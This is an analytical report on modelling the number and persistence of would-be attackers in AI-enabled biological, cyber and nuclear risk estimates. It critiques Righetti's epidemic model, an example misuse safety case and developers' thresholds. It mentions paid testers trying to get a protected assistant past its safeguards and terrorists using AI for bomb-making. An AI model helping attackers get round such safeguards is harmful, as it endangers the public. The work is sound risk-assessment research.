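Overall, attack A looks about four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but both groups succeed more often with attack B. Attack A has the higher average success rate only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If a new defence pushed elite attackers towards attack B, they would succeed more often.

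The 20% success rate for biological plots in START's database could mislead in the same way, because it is based on people who chose biological weapons in the past. More capable attackers who have so far preferred bombs might succeed more often, while beginners drawn in by AI might succeed less often.

### What does the evidence show?

Intent can change a great deal without any new weapon, as the rise in jihadist attacks in the West during the 2010s shows. Righetti also cites studies suggesting that media coverage can spread suicides and public shootings. But copying a biological attack would take months of work, while someone can copy a shooting in days with a weapon they already own. The studies are better evidence that publicity can make people want to act than that it would lead them to seriously attempt a biological attack.

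COVID-19 had no clear effect on al-Qaeda or Islamic State, which is some evidence against a large awareness effect in organisations. But the pandemic also showed that nobody can control where a virus spreads, which may have put off groups with supporters to protect. It also didn't make a weapon much easier to build, so we can't infer from it what would happen if AI did.

The best recent evidence on AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that they described using AI for bomb-building, fixing weapons, planning and logistics. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter as saying that "trial and error can kill you" while AI provides accuracy. This weakens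 the argument that terrorists will avoid new methods because experiments are dangerous.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that some of the Boko Haram interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but that the group's use of AI remained conventional. Boko Haram is an armed organisation at war, so its members had decided to use violence before they had AI. The interviews therefore show how AI changes what existing fighters do, but they don't show whether it leads other people to take up violence.

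Two 2025 bombings linked to AI use don't show whether the attackers would have acted without it. Indian investigators allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube for help with explosives, according to CSIS. Righetti notes that some people with ideologies that might motivate epidemic terrorism have experimented with AI, and cites the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. That attack used a conventional explosive.

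Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) review the wider evidence in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* and conclude that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but they find limited evidence that it significantly improves operational capability. Their article appeared in May, two months before Juelich's study, which gives stronger evidence of operational use. Neither study counts attackers before and after AI became available.

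Even a large change in the number of people attempting to cause an epidemic could go unnoticed. At Righetti's rates, if twice as many STEM graduates had the intent, their attempts would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 a year. If only one attempt in 30 became public, there would be one known case every 25 years instead of one every 50. The lack of a visible increase since chatbots became common is therefore almost no evidence that intent has stayed the same.

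## How does a safety case use assumptions about attackers?

A company has to argue that an AI model is safe to release before it can see whether the model attracts more attackers, so the argument has to assume how many people will try to misuse the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows where these assumptions enter, using a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

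The novices act alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm, compared with about a month in Righetti's model. On Righetti's perseverance curve, about twice as many people last two weeks as last a month, so a developer who used Righetti's number of attempts in this safety case would miss about half of the attempts.

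### The uplift model

The developer calculates the added risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Most of the model's inputs come from a survey of threat-model experts, who specialise in how an attack might unfold.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Expected number of attempts a year | Surveyed experts |
| How long attackers keep going | Surveyed experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, without AI | Surveyed experts |
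| Average harm per success | Surveyed experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
| How many harmful requests an attacker makes in a given time | Experts, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
| Time that the safeguards cost an attacker | Measurements by paid testers |

The model is a version of the general formula, with a single figure for attempts instead of separate figures for actors and attempts per actor:

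Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The average chance of success is ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how common it is to invest that long. The developer weights the chance of success for each length of time by the share of attackers who invest that long, then adds up the results.

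The developer does this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the added risk. The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success rates for an unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would mean that no protected assistant could add risk.

The model represents safeguards as extra time an attacker needs. To measure this, the developer pays testers to try to get the protected assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. If the safeguards add three months to the requests an attacker would make during six months of work, the attacker needs nine months to reach the same chance of success that six months would have given with an unprotected assistant.

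The developer has much better evidence about the safeguards than about the attackers. Clymer and colleagues list five reasons to think that the testers are at least as capable as real attackers, including the testers' credentials, pay and access to resources. They list only "expert assessment" as evidence that the experts' estimates are suitably cautious. The added risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so a bad estimate of that number makes the risk estimate bad even if the safeguards are measured perfectly.

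### An example with three groups of attackers

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Eight give up after one month, one after six months and one after twelve, which is close to Righetti's perseverance curve. Each successful attempt kills 1,000 people, and the safeguards delay an attacker by three months. These figures and the chances of success below are invented.

| Time invested | No AI | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
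|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Six months | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Twelve months | 5% | 20% | 15% |

With the protected assistant, the one-month attackers give up before they get past the safeguards. The six-month attacker has three months left for assisted work, and the twelve-month attacker has nine.

Without AI, the expected number of successes is 1% + 5% = 0.06 a year, or 60 deaths. With the unprotected assistant it is 8 × 1% + 10% + 20% = 0.38, or 380 deaths. With the protected assistant it is 5% + 15% = 0.20, or 200 deaths. The unprotected assistant therefore adds 320 expected deaths a year, and the protected one adds 140.

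The next table changes only the number of attackers in each group.

| Attempts lasting 1, 6 and 12 months | Total attempts | Deaths added, unprotected | Deaths added, protected | Share of added deaths that safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 and 1 | 10 | 320 | 140 | 56% |
| 16, 2 and 2 | 20 | 640 | 280 | 56% |
| 18, 1 and 1 | 20 | 420 | 140 | 67% |
| 7, 1 and 2 | 10 | 460 | 240 | 48% |
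| 9, 1 and 0 | 10 | 180 | 40 | 78% |

Doubling the number of people in every group doubles the added risk. But ten more people who each give up after a month add nothing to the risk from the protected assistant, while one person who keeps trying for a year instead of a month raises it by about 70%. Surveying only how many people would try could therefore produce a badly wrong estimate of the risk.

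The same safeguards prevent between 48% and 78% of the added deaths, depending on how patient the attackers are. Testers can measure how much time a safeguard adds to an attack, but the developer can't calculate the resulting reduction in risk without estimating how many attackers would spend that extra time.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects only how much time an attack takes, not how many people try. If the protected assistant also doubled the number of attempts in every group, the risk with AI would be 400 deaths a year, while the risk without AI would still be 60. The added risk would more than double, from 140 deaths a year to 340, because the extra attackers appear only in the case with AI. Their model also uses the same distribution of patience with and without AI, although quick progress might keep some people going and safeguards might make others quit early.

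Another assumption is that attackers keep using the assistant however much it slows them down. If the safeguards delayed the twelve-month attacker by eleven months, that person would have only one month of assisted work and a 1% chance of success, compared with 5% without AI. The assistant would then lower the calculated risk from this person, which could hide a real increase in the risk from others. Some attackers might keep using an assistant that slows them down, but others would stop. A cautious developer would use the attacker's chance of success with or without the assistant, whichever is higher.

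### What happens when attempts cluster?

The uplift model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time. For rare attacks, this number can only be a long-run average, and many years would have no attempts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

Clustering does not by itself change the expected harm. If each attempt has the same chance of success, ten attempts every year and 100 attempts once a decade lead to the same average number of deaths. Clustering matters more when safeguards stop working, because the safety case relies on the developer noticing and responding in time.

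Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which the safeguards suddenly become useless against everyone. Attempts start at random times, and attackers who are already partway through speed up. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to finish their attempts. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, well before the risk would pass that limit.

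Those three months depend on how many attempts are in progress when the safeguards fail. In the invented example, attempts last 2.6 months on average, so about two are in progress at any time (10 × 2.6 ÷ 12). If a widely reported attack had inspired ten more attempts in the previous few weeks, about twelve would be in progress and the risk could pass the limit much sooner.

The simulation also assumes that the failure does not attract attackers. Suppose the safeguards fail for one month a year and, for simplicity, that anyone who starts in that month gets the full benefit of an unprotected assistant. If the year's ten attackers were spread evenly, fewer than one would start in that month on average, and the failure would add 15 deaths to the yearly total of 200. If half of them started in that month, it would add 90. Clustering raises the average harm in this case because more people attack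 when the safeguards are weakest.

Clusters also make the yearly number of attempts harder to estimate. Experts may give low estimates after several quiet years and high ones just after an attack. A developer could use the number expected in a bad year instead of an average one, but this could block a release that would be safe in most years. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

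### Comparing a risk figure with a threshold

A developer can use a risk estimate to make a decision only if it has said how much risk is too much. Clymer and colleagues do not set this limit, but suggest that developers assign numbers to the risk levels they have defined in words. Righetti tries something similar with the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks from its models.

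Righetti's summary gives OpenAI's level as $100 billion, about the same as the value of the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the main AI scenario. But OpenAI's definition, which Righetti quotes later, requires either thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". The scenario meets the first condition but, at about $100 billion, not the second.

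OpenAI's definition also describes how bad an outcome is, whereas Righetti's figure averages the harm over possible years, nearly all of which have no epidemic. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so each would count as severe harm even without AI. The question is then how likely such an outcome can be before the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI sets this standard in words rather than numbers. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that for misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

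A developer that sets its limit in expected yearly harm should compare that limit with the mean rather than with Righetti's median of 2,000 deaths a year. The mean is about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline, and fitting the same kind of lognormal distribution to the main AI scenario raises it to about 58,000. At the same value per life, the additional 50,000 deaths amount to a loss of more than $400 billion, so the scenario would meet both of OpenAI's conditions.

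OpenAI now also uses a much lower harm threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May, it said that its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

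A lower level of harm requires new estimates of the number of attackers. More people may be willing to kill 50 people than 10,000, and they would have more ways to do it, so a developer can't simply apply Righetti's intent rates for epidemics to the lower level.

Righetti also places the results on the risk matrix from Britain's National Risk Register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. The latest edition is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For malicious risks, the bands cover the chance of an event within two years. Righetti's figures are yearly, so the next table converts them to two-year probabilities, assuming that the two years are independent.

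| Scenario | Chance in one year (90% interval) | Chance in two years (90% interval) | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.3% (0.04–2.8%) | 0.2–1% |
| Main AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2.1% (0.3–24%) | 1–5% |

AI moves the central estimate up by one band. Without the conversion, the baseline would fall in the lowest band and AI would appear to move it up by two bands. Each interval covers three bands, so the uncertainty about each estimate is wider than the one-band difference between them.

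Righetti's figures also cover epidemics that start anywhere in the world, while the register covers risks to the UK and its interests. Some epidemics elsewhere might have little effect on the UK, so the British figure should be lower. The register guides planning and doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so moving up a band is a reason to prepare more but doesn't settle whether a company should release a model.

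British officials could include an attack in the confidential assessment behind the register without estimating its probability or how many people might attempt it. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes two ways a risk could qualify. One was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. The other was credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable.

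### Do developers publish the number of attackers?

According to its 2026 framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN and cyber risks. Any probability of a deliberate attack implies an assumption about how many people will try. But the framework's risk tiers describe only types of attacker, such as "novice actors" with a basic technical background, experts and small organisations. They don't include estimates of how many such attackers exist or would attempt an attack.

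*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares three companies' cyber thresholds and finds that developers have set thresholds in an ad hoc way. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, which the threshold doesn't specify. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a model could cross one of them without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

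The main argument for publishing a number is that outsiders could check it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that when thresholds are hard to compare or audit, a company can justify a release while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. If two companies published their assumptions, an auditor could see whether one had better safeguards or had assumed fewer attackers.

One argument against publishing is that the evidence is too weak. The same paper concludes that there isn't enough evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological risk, and a published figure could look more reliable than it is. This is a good reason to publish a wide range instead of a single number, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because a company that decides to release a model is still relying on some assumption about how many people would misuse it.

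Security is another concern, because published risk analysis can influence attackers, as Brown and Cox argued about terrorism. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials combine attackers' intent, capability and the vulnerability of targets into one likelihood score. For some of the most sensitive risks, the government publishes only an average for a group of risks, to balance openness against national security. But an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack is much less useful to an attacker than a ranking of targets or a description of weak safeguards.

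Righetti published estimates of the number of attackers and their intent, but withheld some of the evidence on whether a released virus would cause an epidemic and offered to share it with some decision-makers. Developers could similarly publish a range for the number of attempts and show the sensitive evidence only to regulators or auditors. This would be especially useful if the estimate drew on police or intelligence records, which Righetti thinks could reduce the uncertainty about intent.

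## How much do the conclusions depend on these premises?

A published range for the number of attackers is useful only if readers can tell which conclusions depend on where in that range the true number falls. An error in the intent rate changes the expected number of deaths proportionally, but it may not affect an estimate of the factor by which AI multiplies the risk.

### When the intent rate cancels out

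In the invented example from the first section, the intent rate cancelled out of the ratio between the risk with AI and the baseline risk, because AI changed only the chance of success. With several classes of people, the intent rate cancels only if it is the same for all of them. Otherwise, the overall increase is an average of the increases for each class, weighted by the class's share of the baseline risk. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the number of capable people doubles among biology PhDs, rises 11-fold among STEM graduates and tenfold among everyone else. These classes account for about 74%, 19% and 6% of the baseline risk. If AI didn't change anyone's intent, it would multiply the total risk by 0.74 × 2 + 0.19 × 11 + 0.06 × 10, or about 4.2.

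AI's overall effect on risk is a weighted average of its effects on each group, so if AI leaves the three intent rates unchanged, it multiplies the risk by between 2 and 11, whatever those rates are. If AI doubles intent among people without a biology PhD, as Righetti assumes, the upper limit rises to 22. The absolute number of deaths has no comparable limits.

Nuclear security analysts have long used a similar shortcut. Nelson and Nelson (2011) explain in *Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons* that analysts often set the yearly chance of an attack to one, calculating the risk as if an attack were certain. Nelson and Nelson consider this adequate for comparing defences at one site, but not for dividing money between sites that attackers may target at different rates. Similarly, an AI developer could compare two safeguards against the same attackers without knowing how many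 there are, although it would still need to know how patient they are. But to divide a budget between biological and cyber safeguards, it would need to know the number of attempts of each kind.

### Recalculating the AI scenario

The next table repeats the hand calculation of Righetti's main AI scenario with different intent rates. It leaves every other input unchanged.

| Intent rates | Baseline, yearly chance of an epidemic | With AI | Increase in percentage points | AI multiplies the risk by |
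|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's, doubled by AI for non-PhDs | 0.16% | 1.14% | 0.97 | 7.0 |
| Righetti's, unchanged by AI | 0.16% | 0.69% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 1 billion for non-PhDs, doubled by AI | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1 billion for non-PhDs, unchanged by AI | 0.12% | 0.26% | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1 billion for everyone, unchanged by AI | 0.0025% | 0.023% | 0.02 | 9.1 |

The increase in percentage points varies by a factor of 48 across these rows, while the multiplier varies by a factor of about four. Estimates of how many times worse the risk becomes therefore depend less on the premises than estimates of how many people die, though multipliers of two and nine could still lead to different decisions.

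Holding intent at its baseline level removes about 46% of the increase, but higher intent alone would cause a much smaller share. If AI doubled intent among non-PhDs without making anyone more capable, the yearly chance would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%. The doubling matters much more once AI has raised the number of capable non-PhDs from about 100,000 to 1.1 million. Most of its effect therefore comes from its interaction with skill, and there is no single correct way to divide that effect between the two.

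The 1 in 1 billion rate comes from Righetti's appendix, which applies it to STEM graduates. Using it for all non-PhDs while keeping the main text's rate for PhDs removes most of the risk that AI adds, because nearly everyone AI makes capable is then very unlikely to try. PhDs would account for 86% of the remaining increase if intent stayed constant. They would also be 300 times as likely to try as everyone else, and Righetti gives no evidence for that gap. Applying 1 in 1 billion to PhDs as well makes the absolute risk far smaller but raises the multiplier to 9.1, because PhDs, whom AI helps least, no longer dominate the baseline.

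### Which inputs make the result uncertain?

The wider an input's interval, the more it contributes to the uncertainty. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, their variances on a logarithmic scale add, and each variance is proportional to the square of the interval's width in powers of ten. An interval that spans a factor of 100 has a width of two, so it contributes four times as much variance as one that spans a factor of ten. The next table applies this to Righetti's intervals for expected deaths at baseline.

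| Input | PhDs: width | PhDs: share of variance | STEM graduates: width | STEM graduates: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent rate | 2.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Laboratory success | 1.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 21% |
| Number of people | 1.0 | 10% | 0.6 | 3% |
| Practical success | 0.4 | 2% | 0.8 | 6% |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 | 3% |

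The method gives an interval for the yearly chance of an attack by a PhD that spans a factor of about 300, as does Righetti's simulated interval of 0.02% to 6%. Righetti also names PhDs' intent and the most severe epidemics as the main sources of uncertainty, which agrees with the table. By contrast, Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated in the cyber models.

But the two largest inputs are uncertain in different ways. The interval for deaths, 100,000 to 10 million, mostly reflects how much epidemics differ from one another, and that variation would remain even if researchers knew the average exactly. A decision based on expected harm needs only the average, which most of the sources Righetti compares put between 1 million and 4.5 million. Using that narrower range raises intent's share of the variance to 58% for PhDs and 47% for STEM graduates.

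Even this average depends on how a modeller treats the worst cases. If Righetti excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

The chance that a release starts an epidemic may account for much more than 3% of the variance. Righetti lists it alongside intent as one of the inputs with the weakest evidence, yet gives it a fairly narrow interval, 10% to 40%. In the survey of experts and superforecasters by Williams and colleagues, answers on whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic exists fell into two clusters. Someone who takes the sceptical cluster seriously might extend the interval down to 1%. With an interval of 1% to 50%, this input would account for 32% of the variance in the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by PhDs, and intent for 44%.

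Testing inputs one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Righetti plots yearly deaths after changing STEM graduates' laboratory success, their intent, or both. Deaths stay below 10,000 a year when only laboratory success is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only intent is raised to one per million. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. In the hand calculation, the changes add 7,000 and 25,000 deaths separately, but 259,000 together. An intent rate of one per million is high, but it is the top of the range that the superforecasters gave when they reviewed the model.

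### How low would intent have to be?

A break-even analysis finds the value of an input at which a conclusion would change. The reader then only has to judge whether the true intent rate is above or below that value, not estimate it exactly. Righetti's summary treats $100 billion a year as a level of severe harm, which is equivalent to about 11,400 extra deaths a year at $8.75 million per life.

The break-even rate depends on how the modeller calculates the extra deaths. The next table scales all three classes' intent rates up or down together. The last column gives the rate for STEM graduates before any effect of AI. Righetti's central estimate of that rate is 1 in 33 million.

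| Method | Extra deaths a year | Extra harm a year | Break-even rate for STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between Righetti's medians | 12,000 | $105 billion | 1 in 35 million |
| Hand calculation, intent unchanged by AI | 13,000 | $115 billion | 1 in 38 million |
| Hand calculation, intent doubled by AI for non-PhDs | 24,000 | $213 billion | 1 in 71 million |
| Difference between means of fitted distributions | 50,000 | $438 billion | 1 in 146 million |

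With the medians, reducing the intent rates by 5% brings the extra harm below $100 billion. In the hand calculation with doubled intent, the rates have to fall by slightly more than half to do the same. That is still small compared with Righetti's interval, which extends a factor of ten in each direction. If every other input were correct and the three intent rates rose and fell together, there would be about a 30% chance that the true rates were below this second threshold.

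Most of the reference classes in Righetti's appendix give rates below at least three of the four break-even rates. The highest central estimate among them, 1 in 100 million from past CBRN cases, exceeds only the break-even rate calculated from the means. The rates from presidential assassination plots (1 in 400 million) and extreme beliefs (1 in 2.1 billion) are below all four. The survey of experts and superforecasters gives a rate of about 1 in 10 million, which is above all four. Whether one concludes that AI would add $100 billion of harm a year therefore depends largely on whether one trusts the historical comparisons or the survey.

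Epidemics also cause illness, lost schooling and economic damage, which Righetti leaves out of the headline results. If including these harms doubled the cost of each epidemic, the intent rate needed to reach $100 billion would halve.

The case for a cheaper measure depends much less on the estimate of intent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the extra harm in the hand calculation with doubled intent. It would be worth the money if the rate for STEM graduates were above about 1 in 3.5 billion, with the other classes' rates scaled to match. All the central estimates are higher. A developer could therefore justify such a safeguard despite great uncertainty about intent, but would need a much better estimate to justify cancelling a product that brings tens of billions of dollars in benefits.

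### How Bunn and Mueller reached opposite conclusions

Research on nuclear terrorism shows how much the results of such models can differ. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) gives an example with two groups capable of nuclear terrorism. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining the material, a 40% chance of then producing a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, or 5.6% overall. The result is a 3.4% chance of an attack each year and 29% over ten years. At $4 trillion per attack, the expected loss is more than $100 billion a year.

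In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology), the political scientist John Mueller counts 20 barriers that terrorists would have to overcome. A group with a 50% chance at each barrier would succeed less than once in a million attempts. With a one in three chance at each, which Mueller considers somewhat more realistic, it would succeed less than once in three billion. Mueller doesn't estimate the number of attempts, but at Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and $4 trillion per attack, even the 50% assumption gives an expected loss of about $2 million a year.

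The next table shows how much of this gap could come from the number of attackers.

| Assumptions | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| Bunn's example: two groups, each with a 30% chance of an attempt per year | 29% |
| Two groups, 20% each | 21% |
| Two groups, 10% each | 11% |
| One group, 10% | 6% |
| Bunn's number of attempts, Mueller's 50% chance at each barrier | 0.0006% |

Bunn bases the number of attempts on three to six known cases in 15 years. For two groups, that is a 10% to 20% chance per group each year, which Bunn raises to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Bunn also thinks there may have been no capable groups until the late 1980s, so an average over a longer period would be lower.

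Mueller questions whether even al-Qaeda was seriously trying. The evidence that it tried to buy uranium in the 1990s comes from one defector, whom others contradict, and a computer it left behind in Afghanistan indicated a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction. If Mueller is right, some of the cases Bunn counts were not serious attempts. But removing most of Bunn's cases would reduce his estimate only by a factor of about five, whereas the two estimates of the chance that an attempt succeeds differ by a factor of nearly 60,000.

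Much of that larger gap still comes from assumptions about people. Bunn's 5.6% is equivalent to an 87% chance at each of 20 barriers, compared with Mueller's 50%. Mueller's calculation is also based on only one try at each barrier. Two independent tries at each would raise the terrorists' chance per barrier from 50% to 75%, and their overall chance from one in a million to about 1 in 300. Some failures, such as an arrest, would end a real plot, but others might only delay it. A persistent group could therefore be thousands of times more likely to succeed than in Mueller's calculation.

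Differences in ability have a similar effect. If one group in ten had a 90% chance of passing each barrier and the others had about 46%, the average would still be 50%, but the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 80, nearly all of it from the most capable groups. Mueller's figure holds only if all groups are about equally able and the barriers are independent. Bunn multiplies fewer steps but has little evidence for the broader probabilities this requires.

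Mueller and Bunn also both expect terrorists to consider their chances before they start. Mueller thinks they would look at the barriers and give up, and Bunn thinks better security would discourage attempts. A modeller who expects a low chance of success should therefore usually expect fewer attempts too, which would widen the gap between the two estimates.

The absence of an attack since 2006 favours Mueller's figures over Bunn's, but only slightly. At Bunn's 3.4% a year, the chance of 20 years without an attack was about 50%, while on Mueller's figures an attack-free 20 years was almost certain. The absence is stronger evidence against higher estimates. A 10% yearly chance would make an attack almost certain within 50 years (US National Defense University Press, 2018), and would have left only a 12% chance of 20 years without one.

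### Do such numbers give false precision?

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that expert estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant data for anyone, however skilled at forecasting, to give it a meaningful probability. They therefore consider numerical estimates of the overall risk misleading.

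Some of their criticisms are convincing. They point out that Bunn's figures for buying nuclear material on the black market rest on two groups that both failed. They also note that some analysts treat terrorists' statements about such weapons as evidence of intent, while others dismiss the same statements as rhetoric. But they misread one of Bunn's inputs when they describe 30% as the yearly chance that a group tries the black market. In Bunn's model, 30% is the share of attempts that use the black market, so the yearly chance is 9% per group.

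The main reply, as with AI developers, is that decisions about defence rely on some estimate anyway. A 2005 paper by Edieal Pinker, quoted by Johns Hopkins APL, calls weighing the costs and benefits of defence "a meaningless exercise" without an assessment of how likely or frequent attacks are. Pinker's argument shows that an estimate is necessary, but it doesn't show that the available estimates are good.

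Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, found much of the research on AI and biology speculative, a complaint similar to that of Downes and Hobbs. The paper's conclusions about what AI can do are now out of date. Its advice to study the whole chain of steps from an idea to a release still holds, and Righetti's model is one attempt to follow it.

Their own argument shows how hard it is to avoid assumptions about intent. They cite estimates that only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials as one reason an attack may remain unlikely even if AI improves access to information. But 30,000 capable people are a small threat only if few of them want to attack. This group would carry out about one attack per century at Righetti's intent rate for PhDs, and about one every three years at the expert survey's rate of 1 in 100,000.

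Bunn says that a model's value lies partly in "highlighting the basis for disagreements", and Downes and Hobbs also want analysts to use models to find disagreements that further research could address. The two sides differ mainly over whether to publish a final probability.

Publishing the calculation lets readers find mistakes that they couldn't find if a report only rated the risk as "high" or "low". In one example, Bunn considers a policy that removes 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. But the calculation starts from the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The correct result is about 15%, so the policy halves the risk instead of cutting it to a third.

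A published interval can also be too narrow. Righetti's main text and appendix give different intervals for STEM graduates' intent. Each spans a factor of 100, but an interval covering both would span a factor of 1,500. Using the wider interval would raise intent's share of the variance in the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by STEM graduates from 50% to about 72%.

However, greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily reduce the expected harm. A lognormal distribution with the wider interval has a median of 1 in 129 million, about a quarter of Righetti's central rate. But its mean is about 1 in 11 million, slightly higher than the mean of 1 in 12.5 million for the main text's interval. Someone who doubts Righetti's estimate but can't rule out its upper end would have a lower best guess but expect about the same number of attacks, so the objection about false precision is not a reason to treat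 the risk as small.

### Which new data would help most?

STEM graduates account for about three fifths of the risk in the main AI scenario, so better data about them would be especially useful. The next table shows how much different discoveries would narrow the interval for the yearly chance that STEM graduates cause an epidemic. It uses Righetti's baseline intervals because there are no separate ones for these inputs in the AI scenario.

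| What researchers learn | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 680 |
| The exact number of STEM graduates | 580 |
| The exact practical success rate | 500 |
| The exact laboratory success rate | 210 |
| The intent rate to within a factor of ten | 170 |
| The exact intent rate | 100 |

Narrowing the interval for intent from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would help slightly more than knowing the laboratory success rate exactly. But laboratory trials are the easier way to make progress, because they are possible now and intent is much harder to study. Even perfect trial results would leave an interval that spans a factor of about 200.

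Estimating the intent rate to within a factor of ten wouldn't require many cases. If researchers knew of every serious attempt in a known population and found three, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 7.8 attempts, slightly less than a factor of ten. It is harder to find out how many attempts never become public. A complete record could easily distinguish Righetti's rate, which implies about 19 attempts by STEM graduates in the last 30 years, from the appendix's rate, which implies fewer than one.

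Police and intelligence agencies are the most likely to have all or part of such a record. They could publish the number of closed cases in which someone worked for at least a month towards a weapon meant to cause mass deaths, grouped by broad type of weapon and the person's level of education. A count from even one large country would show roughly how many attempts the public databases miss, without revealing details of any plot.

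Companies that make synthetic DNA may hold evidence too. Righetti cites research showing that these companies differ in how they handle suspicious orders, including whether they report them to the police or only refuse them. If the companies reported these orders consistently and later learned what investigators found, researchers could count some of the people who went beyond talking about an attack.

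Finding out whether AI increases intent would take much longer. Suppose a complete record showed 6 attempts in the ten years before capable AI systems became common and 12 in the ten years after. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, at least 12 of the 18 attempts would fall in the second decade by chance about 12% of the time.
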